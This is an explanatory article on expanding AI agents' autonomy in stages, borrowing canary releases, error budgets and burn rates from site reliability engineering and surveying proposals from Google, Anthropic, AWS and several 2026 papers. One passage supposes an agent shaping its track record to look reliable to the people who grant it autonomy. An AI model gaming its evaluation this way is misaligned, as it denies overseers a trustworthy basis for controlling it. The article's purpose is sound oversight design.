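# Expanding AI agent autonomy gradually with canary releases and error budgets

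## Canary releases, error budgets and the argument for using them on agents

Progressive delivery means releasing a software change to a small share of users first, measuring what happens, and widening the release only while the measurements stay good. Governor, Harrison and colleagues recount in *Progressive Delivery* (2025) that the name dates from 2017, when a conversation about how Microsoft rolled out its services led James Governor to see one pattern behind several existing techniques. The alternative is to release to everyone at once, as the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024 with a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million devices. Governor and colleagues put the cost at $5.4 billion.

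Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, combined gradual releases with a numerical limit on failure, called an error budget. In 2026 several papers proposed using similar methods to decide how much an AI agent may do without human approval. Whether this works depends on whether agents share certain features that nearly all web services have and that engineers therefore seldom have to think about.

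### One release, from canary to rollback

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook for reliability engineers, defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. The part that receives the change is the canary, and the rest, still on the old version, is the control. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because gas overcame the birds sooner than it overcame people.

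Suppose a service handles one million requests every four weeks, about 36,000 a day, and its current version fails one request in 2,000. Engineers have tested a new version, but test environments never match live traffic exactly, and they missed a defect that makes it fail 20% of requests, the rate Google uses in its worked example. The engineers release the new version as a canary, sending it 1% of the traffic, and keep the current version as the control. In a day the canary handles about 360 requests and fails 71 of them, while the control handles some 35,000 and fails 18. The error rate for the whole service is 0.25%, which engineers might dismiss as a bad day. Measured separately, the error rates are 20% for the canary and 0.05% for the control.

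A program that compares the two rates can stop the release at this point and send the canary's traffic back to the old version, which is called a rollback. In a well-built web service, a rollback takes a routing change or the flip of a feature flag (a switch that turns code on or off while the software runs). If the engineers had released the new version to everyone, about 7,100 requests would have failed that day instead of 71.

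Detecting subtler defects takes more traffic. A version that failed one request in 500 would produce about two failures in three days of a 1% canary, and the old version would produce two or more in the same number of requests about one time in ten by chance. At 10% of traffic, the new version would produce about 21 failures in three days, compared with about five for the old one. This is one reason engineers widen a release in steps. Governor and colleagues describe releasing first to the team itself, then to 1% of users, then to 10%, and so on. Google advises judging the smallest stage by the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and keeping noisier measurements for larger stages. It also advises against measuring everything. A gate with too many oversensitive measurements rejects good releases, and operators learn to ignore it.

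The two versions run side by side because metrics vary a lot over time. Metrics from a Monday release will differ from those of the weekend before it, even if the code is identical. But the canary and the control often share databases and networks, so a bad canary can degrade the control's performance too, and the comparison then shows little difference. Google therefore wants the canary judged against an absolute standard as well as against the control.

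*Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate from Waze, the navigation company, that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. Canary releases protect only against problems in changes that go through them. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two global outages in late 2025 and afterwards built a tool that gives configuration changes gradual rollout, health monitoring and automatic rollback by default. Before that, each team had to put significant effort into doing this for configuration, and practice varied across the network.

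### Service level objectives, error budgets and burn rates

The absolute standard is the service level objective (SLO), which Google's *Implementing SLOs* describes as a target level for the reliability of a service. In practice it is the share of events that must go well over a stated period, such as 99.9% of requests over four weeks. The target is deliberately below 100%. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that a person whose phone is 99% reliable cannot tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% one, and that each further step in reliability may cost a hundred times more than the last.

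Whatever falls short of 100% is the error budget, the number of failures the objective allows:

error budget = (1 − SLO) × number of events

In the example from Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), an SLO of 99.9% over one million requests gives a budget of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 failures. The defective canary described above used 71 of those in a day, about 7% of the budget. A full release of the same version would have used all 1,000 in under three and a half hours. Some teams measure the budget in time instead. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* sets a target of 99.95% over 28 days, which allows about 20 minutes of failure.

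A monthly error budget is slow to reveal problems, so engineers also track the burn rate, which is how fast the service is using its budget relative to the pace that would use it up exactly at the end of the month.

burn rate = observed error rate ÷ (1 − SLO)

Dividing the period by the burn rate gives the time until the budget is gone. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* works this out for an SLO of 99.9% over 30 days. If one request in a thousand fails, the burn rate is 1 and the budget lasts exactly 30 days. If one in a hundred fails, the burn rate is 10 and the budget lasts three days. A total outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes.

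The burn rate determines how urgently people respond. Google suggests calling out an engineer when a service uses 2% of its 30-day error budget in one hour, which is a burn rate of 14.4. If the service uses 10% over three days, a burn rate of 1, the response can wait until the next working day.

Canaries and error budgets also support each other. If a service has an SLO of 99.999%, a total outage uses up its error budget in 26 seconds, too fast for any person to react. If the change that causes the outage reaches only 1% of users, the same budget lasts 43 minutes.

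### When the budget is gone

An error budget policy is a rule, agreed in advance, for what happens when a service has used up its error budget. In Thurgood's example, if the service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent bugs until the service is back within its objective. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong, with at least one top-priority repair. Disagreements about the arithmetic go to the chief technology officer. Halting changes makes sense because changes cause most outages, roughly 70% according to Thurgood.

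The policy also resolves a long-standing conflict between developers and reliability engineers. Companies tend to judge developers by how fast they ship and reliability engineers by how little breaks, so each side has reason to distrust the other's opinion of a risky launch. With an error budget, Google explains, both sides agree on the number beforehand and a neutral monitoring system measures performance against it. Developers who have nearly used up their budget start asking for more testing themselves, because exceeding it would stall their own launch. Google adds an important condition, which is that the reliability team must have the authority to stop launches.

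Some companies stop short of a freeze. At GitLab, a team that overspends its error budget must put reliability work ahead of new features and may face further restrictions after three overspent months in a row, though managers can grant temporary exceptions. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up, and a run of broken releases almost inevitably follows when the freeze ends. A middle course is to slow releases as the budget shrinks.

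### Why the method suits web services

The arithmetic above works because a web service handles many similar events. In Google's example of a low-traffic service, one with ten requests an hour and an SLO of 99.9% may fail only seven times in 30 days, and a single failure, perhaps from a passing network fault, uses 13.9% of the error budget. The similarity of requests matters as much as their number, because the more uniform they are, the less traffic a canary needs before its results represent all the traffic. Malesevic and Heiser, in *AI in SRE*, a 2026 post about Google's operations, concede that a fixed threshold is hard to define for products that customers use in very different ways, as they do much of Google Cloud.

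Failures also have to show up quickly. A web server attaches a status code to each response, so a monitoring program can count failed requests within seconds. For slower work such as video encoding, Google says the canary must last at least as long as one unit of work. Status codes also catch only some failures. If a server returns the wrong person's data with a success code, the monitoring program counts the request as successful.

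An error budget adds failures together, which is reasonable while they are small and roughly alike. Google contrasts a contacts application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. It would consider shutting the second down entirely, however few the cases. In a 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, Falzone and Treynor Sloss of Google wrote that error budgets had worked well for web services that store little between requests. But they said Google's products now face losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and lost data, and that these need "error budgets of zero". The method fails with a budget of zero, because calculating the burn rate would mean dividing by zero, and a team that waits for the budget to be used before acting will act only after the loss. For such cases, Falzone and Treynor Sloss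 recommend analysing in advance how a system could reach a dangerous state. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on this kind of safety engineering.

Finally, engineers can undo a bad release in minutes, but this restores only the code. It doesn't refund a payment that the faulty version took or recall an email it sent. The method tolerates this because most failed web requests do no damage that a retry wouldn't fix. Even the code is getting harder to roll back. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper with the same short title as the post, point out that when AI tools submit dozens of changes in quick succession, going back to the last good version may also remove security patches that arrived in between.

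### The argument for agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps towards a given goal. For example, Google's AI Operator receives an alert about a failing service, investigates the cause and selects a repair. An autonomy level defines which actions an agent may take and what human approval each one needs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels, from L0, where people do everything by hand, to L4, where the agent manages a whole incident. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must approve each repair first, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts without approval. Moving an agent to a higher level is called a promotion, and moving it to a lower one is called a demotion.

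Several papers apply the idea of a staged release to agent autonomy. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a design for governing agents in companies, makes autonomy a function of the remaining error budget, a(t) = g(B(t)), where g never decreases. The agent may do more while the budget is healthy, and human review returns as the budget shrinks. A failed decision is harder to define than a failed request, however. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on agents that run computer networks, requires sustained performance above set thresholds before an agent is promoted, and automatically demotes it only in the categories of incident where its failures exceed a limit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends minimum standards of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot, and stricter standards as its autonomy grows.

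Behind these proposals lies an argument that one can state in five premises. An operator may promote an agent to the next autonomy level if:

1. the operator notices the failures that matter;
2. the operator has observed enough actions to bound the rate of those failures;
3. the operator can catch a worsening and reverse it at bearable cost;
4. the agent's record at this level predicts its behaviour at the next;
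5. nobody, human or agent, has shaped the record to win the promotion.

In software, the argument depends mostly on the third premise. Engineers start a canary knowing little about how the new version will behave on live traffic, which is acceptable because a mistake means a few dozen failed requests and a change of routing. When an agent's mistakes are expensive or permanent, the third premise gives less support, and the operator has to know much more before promoting the agent than a release engineer does before promoting a new version. The argument then depends on the first two premises, and a short run of actions with no serious failure observed is weak support for the second.

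Software engineers rarely have to argue for the fourth premise. The same code handles the same kind of requests whether it serves 1% of them or 100%, so the main new risk in widening a release is load. But promoting an agent from L2 to L3 removes the human reviewer, and the record at L2 reflects the agent and reviewer working together.

As for the fifth, a release candidate is fixed code with no stake in passing its canary, but the people who want to launch it do have one, so Google leaves the measuring to a neutral system. With agents, whoever chooses the tasks, labels the failures or approves the proposals has the same temptation to favor a pass. The agent may have it too, if its training has rewarded looking reliable to the people who decide how much autonomy it gets.

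## What is being widened when an agent gets more autonomy

A canary release increases one quantity, the share of traffic sent to the new version, which engineers can set anywhere from 0% to 100%. An agent's autonomy is harder to put on a single scale because an operator can expand it in several ways. The agent may be allowed to handle more cases, take more kinds of action, act without approval, work longer between checks, or take actions with more at stake. These changes carry different risks, and a track record that justifies one may be poor evidence for another.

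### Five quantities that can grow separately

Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day and gives 5% of them to an agent. The agent can look up orders and propose refunds of up to $50. An employee reviews each case as soon as the agent finishes it and approves or rejects the refund. The shop could relax any one of these limits without changing the others.

| What grows | From | To | Effect on failures |
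|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases handled | 5% of requests | 50% of requests | About ten times as many, of the same kinds |
| Actions permitted | Refunds only | Refunds and changes of address | New kinds of failure, on which the agent has no record |
| Approvals removed | An employee approves each refund | The agent pays refunds itself | Mistakes that the employee used to catch now go through |
| Length of unsupervised runs | One case | A night's queue, which the employee approves in the morning | The agent can repeat one misunderstanding in every case |
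| Value at stake | $50 per refund | $5,000 per refund | The same number, each up to 100 times as costly |

Suppose the agent gets one refund in 50 wrong and the employee catches four of every five mistakes. At the starting limits, the shop pays one wrong refund every five days and loses at most $50 each time. If the shop removes approvals, it pays one a day, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed. If it instead keeps approvals and raises the cap to $5,000, it still pays one every five days, but the largest possible loss on each is a hundred times greater. An error budget that counts only wrong refunds would not reflect this increase.

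The share of cases the agent handles is the closest match to a canary's traffic, provided the shop picks those cases at random. If it gives the agent the easy cases first, it learns little about the hard ones. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) explains that a support team can usually raise customer satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to human staff, but this lowers the share that the agent resolves. Nubank, the digital bank described in the paper, measures both. In its card-delivery service, the share of requests resolved without a human rose by 29 percentage points over earlier versions of the agent, and the satisfaction score rose by 37.

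Because the limits are separate, one arrangement isn't always higher or lower than another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) treats an agent's authority as an envelope of limits on actions, resources, approvals and so on. Envelope A lies within envelope B, written A ≼ B, only if A is no more permissive than B in any dimension, and B then permits every request that A permits. For many pairs, neither envelope lies within the other. The shop could let its agent pay refunds of up to $500 with approval, or up to $50 without. The first arrangement permits larger refunds, and the second permits refunds without approval. Moving between them is neither a promotion nor a demotion, so a gate for "the next level" is meaningful only once the operator has written down every limit that the level sets.

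*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) reduces the dimensions to two. "Autonomy" is how little a human is involved, and "agency" is what the agent can perceive and affect. One example agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It works almost alone but can't alter any official record. Another can update a database or send a formal notice, but only when a person triggers each step. Safin and Balta consider both workable in regulated settings, and see the highest barriers for an agent that acts alone and also writes to official records. They add that how reversible an action is doesn't depend on who authorised it. An official's approval makes a wrong notice less likely, but doesn't make it easier to take back once sent.

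An agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running agents inside companies, a sales agent is allowed to decide on its own whether a caller is a promising customer. On the same call, it negotiates contracts only in shadow runs, where the system records what the agent would do but does not carry it out. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) also assigns autonomy skill by skill. Promotion requires evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human authorisation, while demotion is automatic if quality drops.

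### New versions and promotions

An ordinary canary release tests new software under existing conditions. For an agent, that means running a new model, prompt or set of tools with the same permissions and approvals as the version it replaces. The two versions can handle similar cases side by side, so engineers can attribute a clear difference in results to the new version.

A promotion changes the conditions an agent works under but leaves the agent the same. The operator has no record of the agent at the new level because it has never worked there. The operator can still stage the promotion like a canary release, for example by removing approvals in 1% of cases and comparing those with the other 99%. This limits how many cases can go wrong, but not how much damage each one can do. An agent with permission to delete a production database can delete all of it during a 1% trial.

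For this reason, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes canaries that limit permissions, workload or scope as well as traffic. For an agent that only reads and summarises documents, splitting the traffic may be enough. Agents with more consequential tools also need transaction controls and procedures for remedying what a rollback can't undo.

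Operators learn most if they change one thing at a time. If a team upgrades the model and removes approvals in the same week, a rise in failures could come from either change. But an agent is harder to keep fixed than a web server, because some agents rewrite their own prompts, memory or skills as they work. The agent that receives more autonomy may therefore differ from the one that was evaluated. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* either forbids a candidate to change itself during the canary or treats each resulting version as a new candidate, unless a separate protocol covers the learning. Shajari likewise does not assume that an agent keeps its authority after such a change.

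An agent's authority may also need to be revised when the agent itself hasn't changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that passed its evaluation under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. If a severe market disruption invalidates those assumptions, the evaluation no longer applies, and the system can lower the agent's position limits, require approval for each trade or allow only recommendations. Shajari has tested the design in one setting, with a simulated broker.

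### Capability and the role of the user

An agent's capability is what it is able to do, and its autonomy is what it is allowed to do without a person. An employee, for example, may be able to sign a contract but still need a manager's signature. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil scores the two separately, each from 1 to 5. The capability score sets the highest autonomy level the company will consider, and a risk assessment then determines how far below that level the system should stay.

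ExxonMobil runs two of its systems one autonomy level below what they are capable of. One repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data and can pursue an open-ended goal such as "find and fix data gaps" from start to finish. A person still supervises it and approves consequential repairs, because a badly chosen job to reload old data can corrupt the systems that depend on it. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision but may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues base both decisions on the consequences of a mistake and the chances of checking or reversing it, not on a measured failure rate. They add that the data system could move between advising and acting without a new capability assessment, for instance once the company has better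 rollback tools. That promotion would rest on the third premise, that the operator can reverse a change for the worse, and would not require the agent to have improved.

The best-known levels of this kind come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each of its five levels after the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on capability, it has one agent research the use of generative AI in the United States at each level, with the same model, tools and request.

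At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and asks the agent for a summary or a search query. At L2 the user is a collaborator, who shares a plan with the agent, divides the work with it, and can take over any part. At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may no longer be able to edit its work directly. At L4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it needs something such as a password or consent to a consequential action. At L5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

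These levels mostly describe approvals and how long the agent works unsupervised. They don't specify how many cases the agent handles, which tools it has or how much money is involved. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy but can do very little.

They also propose a way to measure how much user involvement an agent needs. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator repeats the tasks with a user who can give approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. The result applies only to that agent and those tasks. They further propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which an agent operates. The developer would have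 to renew the certificate whenever the model, prompts, tools or working environment changed.

### Google's levels for production incidents

In Google's scheme, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues set it out, each level above L0 hands one more part of the work to software.

| Level | Monitoring | Investigation | Approval of the repair | Carrying out the repair | Directing a multi-step response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
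| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Google's level numbers don't match those of Feng and colleagues, whose L4, with the user as approver, is closer to Google's L2. Google's steps also widen different things. The step to L2 adds actions, because the agent may now carry out repairs. The step to L3 removes approvals. The step to L4 lengthens the agent's runs, because it may try one repair, watch the result and try another until the incident is over.

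Each step also has different requirements. A team reaches L1 more or less by adopting tools that can investigate alerts. L2 requires more confidence that the agent will identify the right repair, and a safe way to carry it out. Google treats the step from L2 to L3 as the critical one, because changes then reach live systems without anyone approving them. To reach L3, an agent must show high precision and reliability in well-defined scenarios, with stronger evidence required for riskier actions. L4 depends mainly on whether the agent is capable of handling complex incidents from beginning to end.

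The evidence comes from past incidents. A program reconstructs what human engineers did from their chat messages, notes and commands, and Google sorts the data into three grades. Human experts verify the Gold labels. Software produces the Silver labels, and Google calibrates it against the Gold ones. Simple automatic rules produce the Bronze labels. The grades matter because errors in the labels can hide the agent's real performance. Suppose an agent picks the right repair in 99% of incidents, but 10% of the labels are wrong. Measured against those labels, it would appear right only about 89% of the time. If the agent tended to make the same mistakes as the labelling program, its score could instead be too high.

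Google gets Gold labels with little extra work by having its incident software suggest which repair ended an incident. The engineer on duty accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion, though a tired engineer may accept a plausible one without checking it. Google also selects a varied sample of incidents for manual review. Every night it tests its agents on recent real incidents. A language model grades the reasoning, but a fixed rule marks the final answer correct only if it exactly matches the human-verified repair, including the program and version, so "rollback" alone would get no credit.

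AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents. After a repair, it waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. If it can't find the cause, or the case lies outside its safe limits, it passes the incident to an engineer with its investigation history. Google has run it on thousands of incidents.

AI Operator has no direct access to the tools that change live systems. It sends each request to a separate control layer, Actus, which turns it into a concrete plan, tests the plan in a dry run, and checks that it addresses an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action. If the agent asks to act at L3 but the risk score is high or the live systems look abnormal, Actus lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. For example, moving traffic away from one group of servers may be safe on a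 quiet night but dangerous at a regional peak. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress or revoke L3 permissions everywhere.

The risk assessment takes into account current deployments, other incidents, the time of day and how much of the service's error budget is left, so AI Operator's level can fall within seconds even when neither the agent nor its past record has changed. The error budget belongs to the service and can run low for reasons unrelated to the agent.

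Papapanagiotou and colleagues are much less specific about how an agent earns L3. They require "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against the Gold data, but don't give the success rate, the number of incidents, the period or the baseline. Without a baseline, statistical significance is a weak requirement. An agent that chose the right repair in 550 of 1,000 incidents would be significantly better than one that was right half the time, but that wouldn't justify letting it act alone. They also don't report AI Operator's error rate, the share of incidents it handles at L3 or how often Actus lowers a request. Their published results are for tools that assist human engineers. Suggested explanations of an incident cut the average time to mitigate it by 10%, and automatically assembled dashboards cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support.

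It is also unclear how much of Google's work happens at L3. In the 2026 Google podcast episode *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, Zelesko, who heads the company's reliability teams, welcomed broad use of agents for investigation. For repairs that change live systems, he said "we definitely want a human in the loop at this point" and that Google permits agents only a limited range of actions. Malesevic and Heiser write that agents mitigate problems autonomously "in some cases". Most likely, L2 remains the norm and L3 is a small exception for minor incidents.

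### Autonomy that grows without a gate

Elsewhere, individual users decide how much autonomy to give an agent, without a written rule for what evidence to look for. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this happens in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%.

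Anthropic attributes the rise to users gradually trusting the agent more, and partly to users adjusting the settings to their preferences. Some of the rise may also occur because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions. Anthropic has since changed the default. In August 2026 it began replacing approval prompts with an automated check for new sessions on most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), so many users now start with fewer approvals, whatever their experience.

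Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, because someone who approves each action can refuse one and seldom has to interrupt. But many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works less well than approval for actions that are hard to undo, because the user may notice the action only after it has happened.

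The longest turns grew as well. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so the change affected a very small part of the work. The increase was gradual and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that more capable models were not the only cause. Users may have trusted the agent more or given it bigger tasks. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time.

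Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. When its own staff used its agent, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Mistakes in METR's tests had no real consequences. The estimate is evidence of capability, but an operator deciding whether to remove approvals would also need to know what happens when the model fails.

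Anthropic also looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, probably in part because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. A gate would normally require more evidence before approvals are removed from complex work, but here approvals became less common without a gate. Most of the actions carried little risk. Anthropic's model classified only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and some of those may have taken place in tests.

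## An error budget for an agent's decisions

Claude Code's users relaxed their approvals without a written rule for when to do so. *The CASE Framework* proposes one for companies. It applies the error budget to decisions, so an agent that makes N decisions in a period has a budget of B = (1 − SLO) × N. Its control rule, a(t) = g(B(t)), makes the agent's autonomy depend on the remaining budget, and the operator stops expanding that autonomy once the budget is gone.

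Suppose a large online retailer has a refund agent that makes 20,000 decisions a month, with an objective of 99.5%. The budget is 0.005 × 20,000 = 100 errors. *The CASE Framework* leaves the choice of g to the operator, and the retailer might choose this one:

| Errors left | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| More than 50 | Pay all refunds itself |
| 21 to 50 | Pay refunds up to $100 itself; an employee approves larger ones |
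| 1 to 20 | Propose refunds; an employee approves each one |
| None | The same, and the retailer considers no new permissions |

This simple version has gaps. A new agent has a full budget, so the rule gives it the most autonomy before it has made any decisions. If the budget resets each month, an agent that exhausts it on the last day can issue refunds without approval again the next morning. A rolling 30-day window removes that jump, but old errors then drop out of the count while employees are approving every refund. Unless the budget also counts the mistakes that employees stop, it will recover even if the agent keeps making them.

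The rule also doesn't account for how quickly the agent makes errors. An agent with 60 errors left might have made the other 40 over 29 days, a burn rate of about 0.4, or all on the first day, a burn rate of 12. The table gives it the same permissions in both cases, so the retailer would also have to track the burn rate.

There is little evidence yet on how the rule works in practice, and none of the three studies in *The CASE Framework* tests it. The paper reserves the rule for the highest of five maturity levels, and all 35 company deployments that it scored from public documents fell in the lowest. Some of these companies may still use the rule, because the scoring treated undisclosed practices as absent, and the lack of one capability (monitoring how agents affect each other) was enough to keep every deployment at the lowest level.

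### Which decisions count as errors

The budget depends on a definition of error, which the operator has to write. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) offers a useful starting point by specifying a task in terms of the outcome the agent should reach, the conditions it must preserve on the way, the actions it may take, and the resources it may use. An agent can fail on any of these four. *The CASE Framework* counts hallucinated actions, scope violations, policy breaches and cost overruns against the budget, along with conventional failures, and these errors fit the scheme fairly well.

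For the refund agent, refunding an order that didn't qualify is a wrong outcome. Changing a customer's address is a scope violation if the agent may only issue refunds, even if the new address is right. Revealing another customer's order is a policy breach, even if the refund itself is correct. Making 400 calls to a language model to process a $12 refund is a cost overrun.

Some errors shouldn't count against the budget. If the agent sends the payment system a badly formed request, receives an error message and corrects the request, no customer is worse off. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this a recovered error and distinguishes it from a failure, which violates what the service promised. An unauthorised disclosure is a failure even if the agent's final answer is correct.

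Other mistakes should count against the error budget even though they trigger no error message. The Agentic AI Foundation's article *How to build reliable AI agent systems for production* describes a customer who asks for a new shipping address on account 123. A typo in the support ticket leads the agent to change account 132 instead, and the customer database reports that the update succeeded. A program that counted only failed requests would record this as a good decision, although one customer's address is now out of date and another's is wrong.

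The operator must also define what counts as one decision. Suppose each refund takes five tool calls, and a wrong refund usually involves one wrong call. If the retailer counts calls instead of refunds, it has 100,000 events a month and a budget of 500 errors. It could then get 500 refunds wrong, or 2.5% of them, and still report that it met a 99.5% objective. Handoffs to employees cause a similar problem. If the agent hands over 5,000 of its 20,000 cases and the retailer counts those as good decisions, the budget stays at 100 errors when it should be 75. Wrongful refusals need particular care because they cost the retailer nothing at the time and some customers won't complain.

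When agents share information, one mistake can also cause many others. *The CASE Framework* gives a hypothetical example in which an agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for stolen credentials and records its conclusion in a store that other agents read. Those agents then lock accounts and quarantine devices, each acting reasonably on what it has read. If the operator counts only the original misjudgement, the episode uses one error from the budget. Counting every wrongful lockout exhausts the budget quickly, which is better because the lockouts are what people suffer.

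### When one mistake costs more than the whole budget

A hundred mistakes of $30 each cost the retailer $3,000 and use up the budget. A single $500,000 mistake uses only 1% of it, so the agent would keep paying every refund itself.

The retailer could weight each mistake by its cost. If a $30 mistake uses one unit of the budget, a $500,000 mistake uses 16,667 units and the agent loses its autonomy at once, but only after the money is lost. Suppose the agent makes such a mistake once in a million decisions. The expected loss is $10,000 a month, more than three times what the retailer would lose if $30 mistakes used up the whole budget. Yet in 98 months out of 100 no such mistake occurs, and the weighted budget doesn't show the risk.

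Weighting also requires deciding how bad each harm is relative to the others. If the retailer counts disclosing a customer's home address as 50 wrong refunds, a month with one disclosure and 40 wrong refunds meets the objective. An agent that makes fewer refund errors can therefore disclose more addresses without exceeding its error budget.

With a separate budget for each severity class, unused allowance for small mistakes can't be applied to larger ones. *The CASE Framework* suggests something similar, a dashboard that shows the budget by class of violation. The retailer might allow 100 mistakes a month under $100 and two between $100 and $5,000, which is a 99.99% objective for the larger ones. The agent's autonomy would then depend on whichever budget is in the worse state.

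However, chance strongly affects whether an agent stays within a budget of two larger mistakes a month. If these mistakes occur independently, an agent that averages one a month will still exceed the budget about one month in 12, and an agent that averages four, twice the allowance, will stay within it about one month in four. Staying within budget is therefore weaker evidence of an agent's reliability for rarer, more serious classes of mistake, and so is exceeding it.

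The classes also have to reflect how much harm an error does, and not every classification does this. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, sorts errors into those within a single agent, those that affect several agents or components, and critical failures such as security breaches. A reasoning error that paid out $500,000 could fall into the mildest class because only one agent made it. The amount lost also depends partly on luck. An agent that reads the wrong line of an order and overpays by $30 might have overpaid by $500,000 on a different order. If the retailer classifies mistakes by what they could have cost, it gets some warning while the losses are still small, but it has to investigate the cause of each mistake.

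The retailer can't allow even one of the worst mistakes. Counting them doesn't help, for the reasons that led Google's engineers to analyse dangerous states in advance, so the operator has to prevent them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computing clusters, does this with permissions. In production, an agent may read data freely and make changes with approval, but it may not delete anything. In the development environment, it may delete with approval. The design also limits how many changes an agent can make in a given time and how much it can spend.

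If the payment system rejects any refund by the agent above $500, the $500,000 mistake can't happen in one step. The cap also turns the error budget into a limit on money. A hundred errors of at most $500 cost at most $50,000, provided the retailer notices each one promptly and acts when the budget runs out. The retailer still needs to limit payments per hour, because the agent could otherwise lose $500,000 in a thousand $500 refunds.

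A prohibition is the only one of the three approaches that works before the first serious mistake, but it covers only actions that software can recognise as forbidden. A payment system can check an amount, but it can't tell that the agent has chosen account 132 when the customer meant 123. The retailer therefore needs prohibitions where it can write them and separate budgets for the remaining mistakes. It may have to keep human approval for decisions where the agent could make a serious mistake that no rule can recognise in advance.

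### Amazon's trust tiers

In August 2026 Amazon's cloud division published a detailed design for adjusting autonomy automatically. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* replaces the monthly budget with a score from 0 to 100, calculated over the agent's last 50 actions. The score is a weighted average of five measurements:

| Dimension | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
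| Accuracy | 25% | Whether the agent completed the task as expected |
| Safety | 20% | Whether it stayed within its boundaries and permitted tools |
| Consistency | 20% | Whether its use of tools matches its usual pattern |
| Compliance | 20% | Whether it reasoned before acting and followed the guardrails |
| Efficiency | 15% | Whether it avoided needless retries and waste |

The score determines one of four tiers. Every new agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests.

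| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Write as well; a human approves high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with an audit afterwards |

An agent with a safety score of zero and perfect marks elsewhere would still average 80 and qualify for T3. AWS therefore adds a safety floor, and an agent whose safety score falls below it moves down regardless of its average.

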